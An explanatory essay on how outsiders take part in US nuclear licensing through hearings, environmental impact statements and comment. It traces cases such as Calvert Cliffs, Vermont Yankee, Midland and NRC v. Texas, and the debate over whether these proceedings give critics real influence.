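# Licensing Hearings, Environmental Review and Public Comment as Openings for Outside Critics

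## How outsiders get a formal say over a hazardous industry

A company that wants to run a reactor, a pipeline or a chemical plant in the United States usually needs government approval first. The law lets outsiders take part in many of these decisions. Neighbours, environmental groups, states and other businesses can read the application and object to it, and some can present evidence or ask a court to overturn the decision. A licensing forum is a proceeding in which a government body must decide whether a company may go ahead, under rules that let others take part. Nuclear power has an unusually well-developed licensing forum, with a history of disputes going back about seventy years.

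The government body is usually a regulatory agency, which Congress creates by statute to oversee an industry or a hazard. An agency can write binding rules, grant or refuse licences and penalise violators, but only as far as its statute allows. The Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) first oversaw civilian reactors, and had the awkward job of both regulating nuclear power and promoting it. Congress abolished the AEC in 1974 and gave its regulatory role to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which has five commissioners and a technical staff. Lawyers call either agency "the Commission".

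### One plant or every plant

Agencies act through adjudication or rulemaking, and an outsider's options depend heavily on which one the agency is using. In an adjudication, the agency applies existing law to a particular case, such as whether a utility may build two reactors on a site. The process looks something like a trial, with parties and evidence. In a rulemaking, which is closer to passing a statute, the agency writes law for a whole class, such as a limit on the radiation any plant may release.

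The Administrative Procedure Act of 1946 governs both. For rulemaking, it requires an agency to publish a notice in the Federal Register, the government's official journal, and let interested persons submit "written data, views, or arguments". The agency must consider these submissions and attach to the final rule "a concise general statement" of its basis and purpose. This process is called notice-and-comment rulemaking. In *Vermont Yankee Nuclear Power Corp. v. Natural Resources Defense Council* (1978), Justice Rehnquist wrote for the Supreme Court that courts generally may not require more than these steps, though an agency may choose to offer more.

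The dispute behind that case shows how a question can move from a licensing hearing to a rulemaking. In 1971 the Natural Resources Defense Council, an environmental group, opposed an operating licence for the Vermont Yankee reactor. The AEC's hearing officers refused its request to consider the effects of reprocessing spent fuel and disposing of the waste. In November 1972 the AEC took up the same question in a rulemaking for all reactors of that general type. More than 40 people and organisations sent written comments. The AEC released its background study in advance and heard oral statements over two days in February 1973, but it allowed no cross-examination or discovery, in which one side compels another to hand over information. The April 1974 rule provided a table of numbers on the waste question for use in each plant's cost-benefit analysis.

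A general rule binds the individual cases that come after it. *Innovation and Atomic Energy* (1979), Linda Cohen's study of reactor licensing from 1966 to 1978, gives radiation limits as an example. Commission rules tied approval to a yearly whole-body dose of no more than 0.5 rem to any individual. An opponent of a single plant could not dispute that figure in the plant's own hearing because it was a generic issue, meaning a question common to many plants that the Commission settles by rule. But the rules also told each plant to keep releases "as low as is reasonably achievable", and an opponent could argue that the plant fell short of that. It was often unclear whether an issue was generic or specific to one plant. In disputed cases, the Commission had discretion to decide which it was, and so whether a hearing would deal with it at all.

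### A reactor permit in the 1970s, step by step

A utility needed two approvals, a construction permit and later an operating licence, and it could do no work on the reactor itself until it held the permit. Rehnquist and Cohen describe much the same route to a permit:

1. The utility filed an application with a preliminary safety analysis, an environmental report and information on competition.
2. Commission staff reviewed the plant's safety. As of 1978 no application had come through this review without design changes that the Commission required.
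3. Staff also reviewed the plant's environmental effects and wrote an environmental impact statement (EIS), the detailed study that the National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA) requires before a major federal action. They circulated a draft, and outsiders could comment on it before the staff issued the final version.
4. The Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards (ACRS), a group of independent experts, made its own safety review and reported to the Commission.
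5. The Commission published notice of a hearing in the Federal Register, at least thirty days ahead.
6. Outsiders who wanted more than a chance to comment filed petitions to intervene. A petition had to show standing, a concrete personal stake in the outcome, and list contentions, which are specific objections to the application.
7. A licensing board held a prehearing conference, ruled on the petitions and cut down the list of issues. For one Duke Power plant, opponents listed 223 and the board allowed about a dozen.
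8. The board, which had three members, held a public hearing. Intervenors, the outsiders it had admitted as parties, could present evidence and cross-examine witnesses.
9. The board issued an initial decision. A party that lost could go to an appeal board, then to the Commission itself if the commissioners chose to hear the case, and finally to a federal court of appeals.

Outsiders could therefore enter at the third step with comments and at the sixth with a petition, and many did. Of the 92 permit cases in Cohen's sample that ended before 1977, only 18 percent were uncontested. The whole sequence averaged 13 months for applications from 1966 and almost 38 months for those from 1970. Some cases took longer. At Seabrook, New Hampshire, according to the Environmental Law Reporter (1978), the lead utility applied in March 1973. The board was still taking evidence in 1976, and then granted the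 permits on a divided vote.

The Midland reactors in Michigan went through nearly every step, and Rehnquist's opinion recounts their case from start to finish. Consumers Power applied in January 1969 to build two units, and two groups, Saginaw and Mapleton, intervened against it. Saginaw sent the ACRS more than 300 written questions, tried to take sworn testimony from its chairman and asked for its documents. The licensing board turned down all of these requests. When the staff issued a draft EIS, Saginaw responded with 119 environmental contentions, which also served as its position for the next round of hearings. It chose not to attend those hearings, which were held in May and June 1972.

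The board granted the permit, the appeal board upheld it and the Commission declined to review it. Opponents of the plant then appealed to the court of appeals in Washington, which held that the EIS was defective because it had not examined energy conservation as an alternative to a plant of that size. The Supreme Court reversed that ruling in April 1978, more than nine years after the application. By then much of the argument was about what Saginaw had put into the record, the documents and evidence before the agency when it decides. The Commission argued that the board had been willing to hear evidence on the conservation contentions that met its threshold tests, and that Saginaw had offered none. Courts judge an agency on its record, so an objection without evidence behind it carries much less weight on appeal.

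### The words of section 189a

Section 189a of the Atomic Energy Act of 1954, codified as section 2239 of the U.S. Code's *Title 42—The Public Health and Welfare*, gives intervenors the right to a hearing. When the Commission considers whether to grant, suspend, revoke or amend a licence, it must hold a hearing "upon the request of any person whose interest may be affected" and "shall admit any such person as a party to such proceeding". The Commission limits this right by reading "interest" to require standing and "request" to require at least one acceptable contention.

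A separate sentence requires a hearing on every construction permit, even if nobody objects. Congress added this mandatory hearing in 1957. The NRC's *Policy Statement on Mandatory Hearings for Reactor Licensing* (2026) traces it to worries in Congress about a lack of transparency at an agency that both promoted and regulated the industry. Congress relaxed this requirement for operating licences in 1962. The amendment, which Counsel Stack's *Hearings and judicial review* lists in its notes on the section, lets the Commission issue the licence without a hearing if it held a hearing on the construction permit and no affected person asks for another.

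The Act does not define "hearing", which left the NRC room to change the format of its mandatory hearing in June 2026. Until then, the hearing came at the end of the process and checked whether the staff's review had been adequate. The public could follow it but not take part. Under the new policy, the hearing is a public meeting near the proposed site, run by an NRC facilitator roughly 30 days after the agency accepts a complete application. Residents can now speak early in the process, but there is no longer an independent check on the staff's finished work, which the NRC calls "simply unnecessary". The NRC made the change without inviting formal comment. Outsiders can still request a contested hearing, which takes place if the agency admits one of their contentions.

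The role of the expert committee, the ACRS, is also shrinking. A rule the NRC announced in November 2026 focuses the committee's reviews on safety-significant issues, including "truly novel or noteworthy" reactor technologies, according to Newsroom America's *NRC Streamlines Advisory Committee Role to Speed Advanced Nuclear Licensing* (2026).

### Commenter, party, petitioner in court

People can take part in a licensing case in roles with very different rights. A commenter can give the agency facts and arguments without proving any stake in the outcome. The NRC's *The History of Nuclear Regulatory Commission Standing and Contention Admissibility Standards* describes a similar role, the limited appearance, in which a member of the public makes a written or oral statement at a hearing. Neither role allows a person to question the company's witnesses. A party can question them, present its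 own case, seek documents from the other side and appeal within the agency. A petitioner in court can ask judges to set the agency's decision aside, but only after the case has left the agency.

Only a "party aggrieved" may challenge an NRC licensing order in court, within 60 days, so critics must first become parties to the licensing proceeding. The U.S. Supreme Court applied this rule in *Nuclear Regulatory Commission et al. v. Texas et al* (2025), which concerned a licence to store spent reactor fuel in West Texas. A Texas state agency and Fasken Land and Minerals, a local ranching, oil and gas business, both commented on the draft environmental impact statement. Fasken also petitioned to intervene, but the NRC refused because Fasken had not shown a genuine dispute on a material issue, and an appeals court upheld the refusal. After the NRC granted the licence in 2021, Texas and Fasken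 sued, and a different appeals court cancelled the licence. The Supreme Court reversed that decision by six votes to three because neither Texas nor Fasken had become a party. Their comments on the draft did not give them that status.

Under the ruling, a person whom the NRC shuts out can still ask a court to review the exclusion, as Fasken did. The Court also accepted that in a rulemaking, where nobody formally intervenes, something less, such as submitting a comment, may be enough to let someone sue.

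### Five levers, and where to find them

A forum may give a critic up to five means of influence: advance notice, access to documents, an agency duty to give reasons, the power to delay, and appeal to a court.

Critics who receive notice of a plant before construction can still hope to change it. Access to documents lets them argue about the actual design, although Midland shows that a board could refuse to open some files. The agency must also give its reasons in writing, and a court can later test those reasons against the record.

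In the 1970s, a utility could not start work on a reactor before getting a permit, so every extra month of licensing left capital idle and might force it to buy electricity elsewhere. Cohen cites a Congressional Budget Office estimate of $3.6 million a month, about a third of one percent of construction cost, and fuller estimates of more than twice that share. A RAND Corporation analyst disagreed and thought permit time probably had no significant effect on a plant's cost. If the higher figures are right, a long hearing puts pressure on a company whether or not the objection has merit.

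Of the critics' sources of leverage, delay is the one the NRC is now working hardest to reduce. It proposed new hearing rules in *Streamlining Contested Adjudications in Licensing Proceedings*, took comments until April 2, 2026, and announced the final version in October. According to Newsroom America's *NRC Finalizes Contested Hearing Rule, Targets Six-Month Resolution for Simplest Cases* (2026), most contested hearings should now end in about a year. They will begin as soon as practicable after the agency admits a contention, whereas before they began after the staff finished its technical review. Intervenors may therefore have to start arguing before they see the staff's conclusions.

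Intervention is only one of the openings that American law provides, and the others carry fewer levers or different ones.

| Opening | What the outsider does | What it sets in motion | Main levers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intervention | Petitions to become a party to one licensing case | A contested hearing, if the agency admits a contention | All five |
| EIS | Comments on the draft study of a project | A revised, public study before the agency decides | Notice, documents, reasons, some delay |
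| Comment on a rule | Sends written views on a proposed rule | A final rule with a statement of its basis | Notice, reasons, often a court |
| Citizen petition | Asks an agency to make, change or enforce a rule | An answer from the agency | Reasons |
| Citizen suit | Sues a violator, or an agency that has failed in a required duty, where a statute allows it | A court case | A court |
| Public advocate | Relies on a government office that argues for the public, such as a state utility consumer counsel | A funded opponent before the regulator | Those of a party, at public expense |

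People who have studied or fought in these proceedings disagree about their value. Some think the proceedings give critics real power, because an agency that must answer evidence in public and may lose in court will change plants and rules it would otherwise have left alone. Others think they use up critics' money and energy without effect, because the agency sets the limits of the hearing and has all but decided the outcome. A third group thinks they let outsiders block too much, because even a weak objection can delay a company by months or years and kill a project that would have served the public well.

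## The view that formal proceedings give critics real power

Joseph Sax, a law professor at the University of Michigan, developed the best-known version of this view, which began with distrust of agencies. In *Emerging Legal Strategies* (1970), he argued that agencies were too single-minded, and too close to a few constituencies, to adapt to new public concern about the environment. One of his examples was highway departments, which critics accused of still looking for the shortest and cheapest route. According to Frank Grad's review *Sax—Defending the Environment* (1972), the main claim of Sax's 1971 book *Defending the Environment* was that agencies fail the public partly because the industries they regulate have co-opted them, and partly because they are busy protecting themselves.

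Sax's remedy was to let private groups sue on the public's behalf. He argued that judges are outsiders to the dispute and have no constituencies to please. A citizen can also start a lawsuit without waiting for an official to act. Sax even counted judges' lack of technical knowledge as an advantage. A highway commission can calculate that one route costs $20 million less than another, but it has no special skill in deciding whether the scenery along the more expensive route is worth the extra money.

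He also wanted judges to stop a project if it was unclear whether lawmakers had meant to allow it, until its promoters obtained explicit permission from the legislature. Something similar happened to a proposed expressway along the Hudson River, which Sax's essay *Rockys Road* used to show how easily powerful people can put pressure on an agency. Opponents were able to halt the work because it included a dike, which needed the approval of Congress.

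Grad, a law professor at Columbia, agreed that courts should be able to stop irreversible damage quickly, but he thought Sax expected too much of them. Sax never defined "the public interest", and a trout fisherman and a worker at the local paper mill may see it very differently. Lawsuits are also better at stopping a bulldozer than at controlling a factory's emissions year after year, which takes a permanent agency with staff and equipment.

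In 1957, a House committee wrote that open discussion of a reactor's hazards seemed "the most certain way of assuring that the reactor will indeed be safe". In March 1974, a nuclear appeal board reviewing the River Bend reactors in Louisiana rejected the idea that intervenors contributed little. It wrote that many of the substantial safety and environmental issues the boards had examined "were raised in the first instance by an intervenor". The board's statement appears in Environmental Law Reporter's *Agency Funding of Indigent Public Interest Intervenors in Administrative Proceedings* (1976).

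The board's opinion carries some weight because its members heard appeals from many plants and had nothing to gain by flattering the plants' opponents. But "many" is imprecise, and an intervenor can raise an issue without getting the plant changed. The best evidence for the view is a court case in which the effect on the government is easier to trace.

### What NEPA asked for and what the Commission did

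The National Environmental Policy Act took effect on January 1, 1970. Its section 102(2)(C) is the source of the environmental impact statement, which the Act calls a "detailed statement" and also requires for proposed legislation. The statement must cover:

- the environmental impact of the action;
- any harm that the agency cannot avoid if it goes ahead;
- alternatives to the action;
- the relationship between short-term uses of the environment and its long-term productivity;
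- any irreversible commitment of resources.

The responsible official must first consult other federal agencies with relevant expertise. The statement and the comments on it then go to the President, to the Council on Environmental Quality, which NEPA created, and to the public. They must also "accompany the proposal through the existing agency review processes", and much of the later dispute was about what "accompany" meant.

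Before NEPA, the Atomic Energy Commission maintained that radiation was the only environmental harm it had authority over, and a federal appeals court agreed. The Commission therefore did not consider thermal pollution, the damage that warm water from a plant can do to a river or bay. The new law ended that position, but the Commission was slow to respond. It issued a short policy statement in April 1970, proposed rules in June and adopted them on December 3.

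Under these rules, known as Appendix D, a utility had to submit its own environmental report, and the Commission's staff then prepared the detailed statement. Critics accepted this part but objected to what happened when the case reached the licensing board. If no party raised an environmental issue, the board would not consider any. The report and the statement would accompany the application, but the board would not receive them in evidence.

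The Calvert Cliffs' Coordinating Committee opposed two reactors that Baltimore Gas and Electric was building on Chesapeake Bay in Maryland. The utility had received its construction permit before NEPA became law. According to Environmental Law Reporter's *Landmark decision on the National Environmental Policy Act* (1971), the committee first sued on November 25, 1970. It asked the court to make the Commission require the utility to show why construction should not stop during a full environmental review. Four days after the Commission adopted Appendix D, the committee sued again to challenge those rules, joined by national organisations including the Sierra Club and the National Wildlife Federation.

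### The ruling of July 1971

The U.S. Court of Appeals for the D.C. Circuit decided both suits on July 23, 1971, in *Calvert Cliffs' Coordinating Committee, Inc. v. U.S. Atomic Energy Commission*. Judge J. Skelly Wright wrote the opinion. The challengers had attacked four parts of Appendix D and won on all four.

Wright was harshest about the rule that let a board ignore environmental questions nobody had raised. He called it a "crabbed interpretation" that "makes a mockery of the Act". He saw no point in having the environmental statement accompany an application if the board could ignore it. He held that even in an uncontested case, a board must check that the staff's environmental review was adequate and judge for itself the balance the staff had struck. The Commission could not rely on outsiders to find every problem, because there would not always be an intervenor with "the information,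 energy and money" to do it.

Appendix D also barred parties from raising environmental issues other than radiation in any hearing announced before March 4, 1971, fourteen months after NEPA took effect. The Commission said it needed an orderly transition and that the country urgently needed electricity. Wright answered that the boards already heard evidence on health and safety and could add environmental evidence without much trouble. He reasoned that an urgent need for one plant might justify a strict time limit in that plant's case, but not a ban covering all plants.

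The legal dispute over water quality was closer. If another agency certified that a plant would meet its environmental standards, the Commission treated the matter as settled. Wright objected that a certificate shows only that damage will stay below a set limit. He reasoned that the licensing agency must still weigh the remaining damage against the plant's benefits, because no other agency is in a position to do so. The Environmental Law Reporter thought the Commission's reading of the statute was also reasonable. Senators Henry Jackson and Edmund Muskie, who sponsored NEPA and the water quality bill, had both indicated that a certificate would excuse the licensing agency from studying water quality. Congress overrode part of Wright's holding in the water pollution law of October 1972, which bars licensing agencies from using NEPA to review discharge limits set under that law.

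The last rule concerned plants like Calvert Cliffs, which had a construction permit from before NEPA but no operating licence yet. The Commission would collect environmental reports on them during construction but would not consider ordering design changes until the operating licence stage. Wright wrote that changes might cost so much by then that the hearing would become "a hollow exercise". He told the Commission to consider changes while they were still affordable. He did not order it to pause construction during the review, but he told it to think "very seriously" about doing so.

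### Why a court could enforce a duty to study

Wright's reasoning depended on a difference between two sections of the Act. Section 101, which sets out the goal, requires the government to use "all practicable means" to protect the environment, consistent with other essential national policies. That wording leaves officials a lot of discretion, and Wright accepted that courts could rarely overrule the balance an agency struck.

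Section 102 lists procedures that agencies must follow "to the fullest extent possible". The Commission thought this phrase left it room for judgement, but Wright thought it left very little. He had good evidence, because the members of Congress who settled the final text had explained that no agency should use the phrase to avoid compliance. An agency could depart from the procedures only where they clearly conflicted with its existing legal obligations, and not because of delay, expense or administrative difficulty.

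A judge could therefore enforce NEPA without deciding whether a reactor was worth building. The court only had to check whether the agency had considered the environmental effects of the particular project fully and in good faith. If it had not, the court had to reverse the decision. Wright also thought the statement gave people who had taken no part in the original decision enough information to weigh the costs and benefits themselves.

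### Backlog, new rules and temporary licences

The Commission accepted its defeat quickly. On August 27, 1971, its new chairman, James Schlesinger, announced that it would not appeal, as the American Nuclear Society's *Nuclear Plant Construction Delay and Cost 8* recounts. On September 9 it published a revised Appendix D, effective immediately, which made the Commission responsible for assessing a plant's whole environmental impact, including its thermal effects, against the alternatives and the need for power. Schlesinger told utility executives that he understood their nostalgia for the days when they could settle plans for a new power station privately with landowners and local officials, but that the public now insisted on being consulted and the industry would have to get used to it.

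The ruling created what Cohen calls a "tremendous backlog" because it applied to plants whose licences were already pending or issued. Late in 1971 the magazine Resources counted 97 reactors with applications pending, about a third of them already under construction. Five operating licences issued since NEPA took effect also needed review, as did three fuel reprocessing facilities and ten reactors running at reduced power on provisional licences.

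Officials worried about blackouts. In October 1971 John Nassikas, chairman of the Federal Power Commission, warned Schlesinger that nuclear plants not yet running were supposed to supply 16 percent of the country's reserve capacity for the following summer, and more than 40 percent in several regions. Congress responded with an Act of June 2, 1972, which for about a year let the Atomic Energy Commission issue temporary operating licences without a NEPA review.

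The rules took longer to settle. Revised Appendix D was only an interim statement of policy, and the Atomic Energy Commission's *Implementation of National Environmental Policy Act of 1969* (1972) amended it that May to remove an obsolete requirement. In 1974 the Commission decided that a utility could prepare the site and do other limited work before it had a construction permit, once the environmental and site reviews were complete. In July of that year it incorporated changes to Appendix D into a new Part 51 of its regulations.

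Accounts of the case often go further and claim that nuclear licensing stopped altogether. Wikipedia's *Calvert Cliffs' Coordinating Committee, Inc. v. Atomic Energy Commission* puts the halt at eighteen months for all plants, with no footnote for the claim. The records of the time do not support it:

- Licensing boards kept working. The Midland board authorised construction permits on December 14, 1972, less than seventeen months after the ruling.
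- From June 1972 the Commission had power to issue temporary operating licences.
- Construction mostly continued. Resources found partial suspensions in a few cases, largely over transmission lines, and no general moratorium. Cohen notes that the Commission let work proceed in some cases before the environmental review was complete, though utilities faced the threat of sudden halts and sometimes the real thing.

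Grad's review contains a similar exaggeration. Citing the New York Times, it blames the ruling for indefinitely delaying the construction of 112 atomic facilities. The reactors that Resources listed as needing review also total 112, excluding reprocessing facilities, so the figure probably counts plants awaiting new paperwork rather than plants that could not be built. The ruling slowed licensing, but "backlog" describes the result much better than "halt". A later section discusses how much of the industry's delay came from outsiders.

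### How one committee changed the rules for every agency

The committee won with three of the five levers: notice, reasons and a court. The Commission published its proposed rules in June 1970, which gave the critics time to submit substantial objections. The comments alone achieved little, since the final rules differed only somewhat from the proposal. But the Commission had to explain its choices, and Wright rejected those explanations one by one. Sax's argument fits this sequence well, because the agency heard the objections and largely kept its rules until a judge told it to change them.

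The committee gained much less from delay. It had wanted construction at Calvert Cliffs to stop during the review, but in November 1971 the Commission let work continue because it judged that further construction would do little environmental harm and that stopping would be very expensive after so much spending. Access to documents mattered more to later critics, who could expect a staff study that covered water pollution and alternatives, and a licensing board that had to read it.

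The case mattered beyond Maryland mainly because of the second lawsuit. A victory over the Calvert Cliffs permit alone might have changed one plant, but by attacking Appendix D, the committee and its national allies put the rules for every reactor before the court. NEPA addresses "all agencies of the Federal Government" in the same words, so Wright's reading of it applied equally to highways and dams. Other courts of appeals did not have to follow his reading, but it was the first thorough appellate reading of the statute, and the Environmental Law Reporter wrote within weeks that it had implicitly put every federal agency on notice. Anderson (1973), in *NEPA and Federal Decision Making*, counted 149 separate NEPA lawsuits in about three years, and most of the courts' interpretations concerned section 102(2)(C).

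### A duty to study, and a plant that opened

The reasoning that made NEPA enforceable also limited what critics could win with it. An agency that studies the harm properly may still approve the project. Wright wrote that it was pointless to consider environmental harm without seriously considering how to avoid it, but he left the final choice with the agency. The Supreme Court has since narrowed the courts' role further, telling judges in *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County* (2025) to defer substantially to agencies on these studies.

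Sax raised this problem before the ruling, when he testified to a congressional committee in Michigan in 1971 (*Statement of Joseph L. Sax, Professor of Law, University of Michigan*). He complained that federal judges spent their effort checking whether agencies had held hearings and given reasons, and avoided the merits. His example was a case about the pesticide DDT, which the court of appeals in Washington had twice sent back to the government for more proceedings and was now hearing a third time. He wanted Congress to give every person a right to a decent environment that judges could enforce directly, as they would a contract. Wright's reading of NEPA gave critics a stronger version of the procedural review that Sax thought inadequate.

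Some of this worry also appears in early studies of NEPA. Anderson warned that an agency could satisfy section 102(2)(C) with "an archive of disregarded assessments" and still fail the purpose of the Act. According to *NEPA in Practice*, nearly all agencies had concentrated on producing impact statements and paid little attention to the rest of the law.

At Calvert Cliffs, the Commission completed its environmental review and licensed the first reactor in 1974, and the reactor began producing electricity in 1975. The second reactor later received a licence to load fuel while court decisions had again paused full-power licensing.

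## The view that hearings absorb critics without effect

Calvert Cliffs opened even though its critics had won in court. Most reactor opponents in those years won less, and some observers concluded that hearings kept critics busy without giving them any influence over whether a plant was built.

Harold Green, a law professor at George Washington University, thought the hearings dealt with the wrong questions. Green argued in *Nuclear Power Licensing and Regulation* (1972) that deciding whether a reactor's benefits justify its risks is essentially political. But the hearings were about complex technical issues of plant safety, and the AEC and the utility were usually on the same side. Someone who thought the country should not build reactors at all had to argue about the design of one plant against two teams of engineers. In the title of a 1974 article, Green called public participation in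 reactor licensing "the great delusion".

In *Citizen Groups and the Nuclear Power Controversy*, also from 1974, Steven Ebbin and Raphael Kasper put more weight on timing, arguing that the Commission's staff and the utility had already settled the main technical questions between them by the time citizens reached a hearing. The order of events supports this. In the 1970s the staff finished its safety review and obtained its design changes before the hearing, so it normally arrived ready to defend the plant.

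Donald Elliott, a former general counsel of the Environmental Protection Agency, made a similar complaint about rulemaking. In *Re-Inventing Rulemaking* (1992), he compared public comment to Japanese Kabuki theatre, as a highly stylised, formal display of something that really happens elsewhere. Sant'Ambrogio and Staszewski, in *Democratizing Rule Development*, place much of the real activity before the agency publishes its proposal. Agencies make many of their most important decisions and are most open to alternatives at that stage, so a critic who waits for the comment period has missed the best chance to change the rule.

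All these writers claim that the forum directs opposition towards questions the agency has already settled. Nuclear licensing is a good test of this claim because the Commission set out in writing what a licensing board could hear.

### Questions that no board would hear

As with the radiation limits, an opponent in a licensing case could argue that a plant broke a Commission rule but not that the rule was too lax. Cohen notes that the Commission allowed exceptions only in very unusual circumstances.

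In the dispute over nuclear waste at Vermont Yankee, the plant's own hearing excluded the issue and the later rulemaking allowed no cross-examination, so opponents could not question the government's waste experts under oath in either proceeding.

The NRC kept this limit when it rewrote its hearing rules in 1989. Its draft had described contentions as disputes over "law, fact or policy", and some commenters worried that opponents would use the word "policy" to attack Commission policy in individual cases. The NRC deleted the word and explained that it had never meant to allow such attacks.

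There are good reasons for excluding generic issues from hearings. Otherwise, dozens of boards would hear the same evidence and might reach different answers. A critic who wins in a rulemaking also wins for every plant at once, much as the Calvert Cliffs committee did by attacking the AEC's general rules. Some reformers wanted to settle more issues this way. Bain (1978), in *Informal Rulemaking*, looked to general rules to speed up licensing after the AEC's new hearing procedures of August 1972 failed to. But this arrangement is only as fair as the rulemaking. If the agency has made up its mind before it asks for comments, as Elliott thought was normal, sending critics from the hearing to the rulemaking gives them very little.

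### The test for a contention, 1973 to 1989

An issue specific to one plant still had to pass the test for contentions. In *BPI v. Atomic Energy Commission* (1974), reported in Environmental Law Reporter, a federal appeals court accepted that the Commission could require someone to show more than an affected interest before making them a party.

The test was easy to satisfy at first. A petitioner had to give the basis for each contention with "reasonable specificity". According to the NRC's own history of the rules, the board checked only three things:

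- whether the contention was specific enough;
- whether it gave a reason;
- whether the issue belonged in an individual licensing case.

The board could not consider whether the contention was likely to be true. In a 1973 case about the Grand Gulf reactors in Mississippi, an appeal board held that petitioners did not have to offer any evidence at this stage. Boards were even more lenient with people who had no lawyer.

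Pressure to change the test grew after the accident at Three Mile Island in 1979, when hearings became longer and Congress complained about delay. James Tourtellotte, an NRC lawyer who had written an article subtitled "Come on in, the Quagmire is Fine", chaired a task force on reform. He wanted petitioners to show some evidence before a board admitted them to a hearing.

B. Paul Cotter, the chief judge of the licensing boards, disagreed. He thought most of the fighting over contentions arose because petitioners had to write them before the staff had published its evaluation. He proposed a later deadline, close to the release of the staff's safety report, and more power for judges to dismiss claims without merit. The NRC rejected the later deadline. It reasoned that, except on environmental issues, a hearing was about whether the application met the regulations, not about the quality of the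 staff's work.

The commissioners approved the stricter test by five votes to none on June 28, 1989 (Chilk, 1989, *Staff Requirements*). A petitioner now had to supply a concise statement of the facts or expert opinion behind each contention, with sources. The petition also had to show a genuine dispute with the applicant on a material issue and identify the parts of the application the petitioner considered wrong. If the application left out something it should have covered, the petitioner could explain the omission instead.

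More than 150 people and organisations had commented on the proposal. Utilities mostly supported it, while states, local governments and public interest groups generally opposed it. The opponents' best objection was that petitioners needed evidence to become parties, but only parties could use discovery to get evidence from the company. The NRC replied that the application and its multi-volume safety and environmental reports would be open to the public months before contentions were due, and that a single fact or expert opinion might be enough. The utility would still have to prove that the plant deserved a licence.

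The comments had some effect. The draft would have let a board reject a contention if the petitioner seemed unlikely to prove it. Commenters objected that this meant judging the case before hearing it, and the NRC removed that provision but kept the requirements for evidence and a genuine dispute.

### One contention under both tests

An invented example shows how much difference the change made. Suppose a utility wants to build a reactor beside a river. A local group fears that a flood could disable the diesel generators that run the cooling pumps when outside power fails. The group submits one sentence saying that the plant's flood protection is inadequate because the river could rise high enough to reach the generators.

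Under the old test, a board would probably have admitted this contention, because it identifies a hazard and the equipment at risk, gives a reason, and concerns one site. The board could not ask whether the river had ever risen that high. Once the contention was admitted, the group could demand the utility's flood calculations and cross-examine its engineers, and it might build its whole case that way.

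After 1989 a board would have to reject the same sentence because it contains no evidence and does not mention the application. To get a hearing, the group would have to read the safety report and find, for example, that it puts the highest credible flood at 22 feet and the generators at 24 feet. The group could then cite a state record of a 25-foot flood in 1936 and name a hydrologist who thinks another is likely. The board should admit this contention because it has a source and an expert and disputes a specific figure that matters to the plant's safety. The group would not have to prove the hydrologist right until the hearing.

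The board would still reject some similar contentions. It would refuse a complaint that the NRC's staff had checked the flood study carelessly, because a safety contention has to be a dispute with the applicant. It would also refuse an argument that the NRC's flood regulations were too weak for every plant, because it would treat this as an attack on a rule.

The stricter test is hardest on a group that suspects the 22-foot figure is wrong but has no record that contradicts it. The proof might be in the utility's files, but the group could use discovery to get them only after the board had admitted a contention, so it might never get a hearing even if it was right about the flood.

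### 223 issues and 500 contentions

The NRC had a serious complaint about the old test. According to its history, petitioners could satisfy the test by copying contentions from another reactor's case, whether or not they understood them. Some intervenors had no evidence of their own and hoped to find some by questioning the company's witnesses, which the NRC called a "fishing expedition". Boards then spent months or years in conferences and negotiations removing weak claims.

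The NRC's main example is the Shearon Harris plant in North Carolina. Opponents proposed 500 contentions, the board admitted 60 for discovery, and after two years of negotiation the parties litigated about 10. At Duke Power's McGuire plant, in the same state, opponents listed 223 issues and the board allowed about a dozen. The boards therefore heard roughly 2 percent of the objections at Shearon Harris and 5 percent at McGuire.

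These figures do not settle whether boards were right to throw out nearly every objection, because they do not show how many of the rejected objections were sound or how many repeated one another. A believer in the "great delusion" can therefore cite the high rejection rate as proof that boards dismissed nearly everything, while the NRC can cite it as proof that nearly all the objections deserved rejection.

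The two cases show that the old test was less generous than it looks. Both came before 1989, so boards were already discarding most objections under the lenient rule, but later in the process. The delay helped the opponents at Shearon Harris, who could seek documents on 60 subjects although they litigated only about 10. The 1989 rule moved much of the sorting to the start, which spared the utility and the board a lot of work but denied critics access to documents on any contention that failed.

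### Less formal hearings after 2004

The NRC next changed the hearing itself. In the 1950s the AEC had insisted that the law required formal hearings, with sworn testimony and cross-examination. It hoped these trial-like hearings would help resolve complex issues and build public confidence in its decisions. By one account, it also wanted to answer the suspicion that its job of promoting nuclear power influenced its judgement of safety.

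The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Changes to Adjudicatory Process* (2004) rejected that reading of the law. The Act requires "a hearing" but does not specify a formal one, and the NRC had found that trial procedures were often slow and expensive without improving the record. Under the new rules, most reactor cases replaced traditional discovery with a duty to disclose relevant documents. Board members ask most of the questions, and the parties can suggest what to ask. The NRC also extended the 1989 contention test to informal hearings, so they were no easier to get into than formal ones. The NRC did not expect this to reduce participation, because petitioners had "generally" been able to meet the test in formal cases.

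Opponents challenged the rules in *Citizens Awareness Network v. NRC*, arguing that Congress meant to guarantee formal hearings. The First Circuit, a federal appeals court in Boston, upheld the rules in December 2004. Public Citizen, an advocacy group on the losing side, stresses that the NRC had to make concessions about the scope of the rules to win. The judges warned that if the agency departed from what it had told them, "nothing in this opinion will inoculate the rules against future challenges".

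The ruling, like an earlier one that upheld the 1989 test, answers the charge that the NRC broke the law but not Green's complaint that lawful hearings dealt with the wrong questions.

Victor Gilinsky, a former NRC commissioner, thought the agency's motives were worse than it admitted. In a 2008 essay that appears as Three Mile Island Alert's *NRC should allow the public to fairly participate in its licensing hearings*, he wrote that nothing had occupied the commissioners since 1975 as much as sidelining members of the public who took part in hearings. His experience inside the agency makes this hard to dismiss, though it is one man's judgement of his colleagues. *Comments on NRC Public Participation Process* (2013), a letter to the commissioners from a lawyer who had represented intervenors for more than thirty years, describes a "steady constriction" of hearing rights. It argues that Congress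 had offered those rights in return for exempting nuclear plants from state and local regulation and limiting the industry's liability for accidents.

More formal procedures would not necessarily have served critics better. Hammond (2016), in *Public Participation in Risk Regulation*, points out that people who want protection from frightening risks often press for formal procedures, which then limit how they can take part. She also describes an agency using outside views productively at the underground nuclear waste repository near Carlsbad, New Mexico.

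Righetti (2026) is more positive about the present system. She examined the licensing and siting of the Natrium reactor project and found that federal and state procedures, though imperfect, give the public many opportunities to participate. Green and Elliott never denied that such opportunities existed, but they doubted that using them changed anything.

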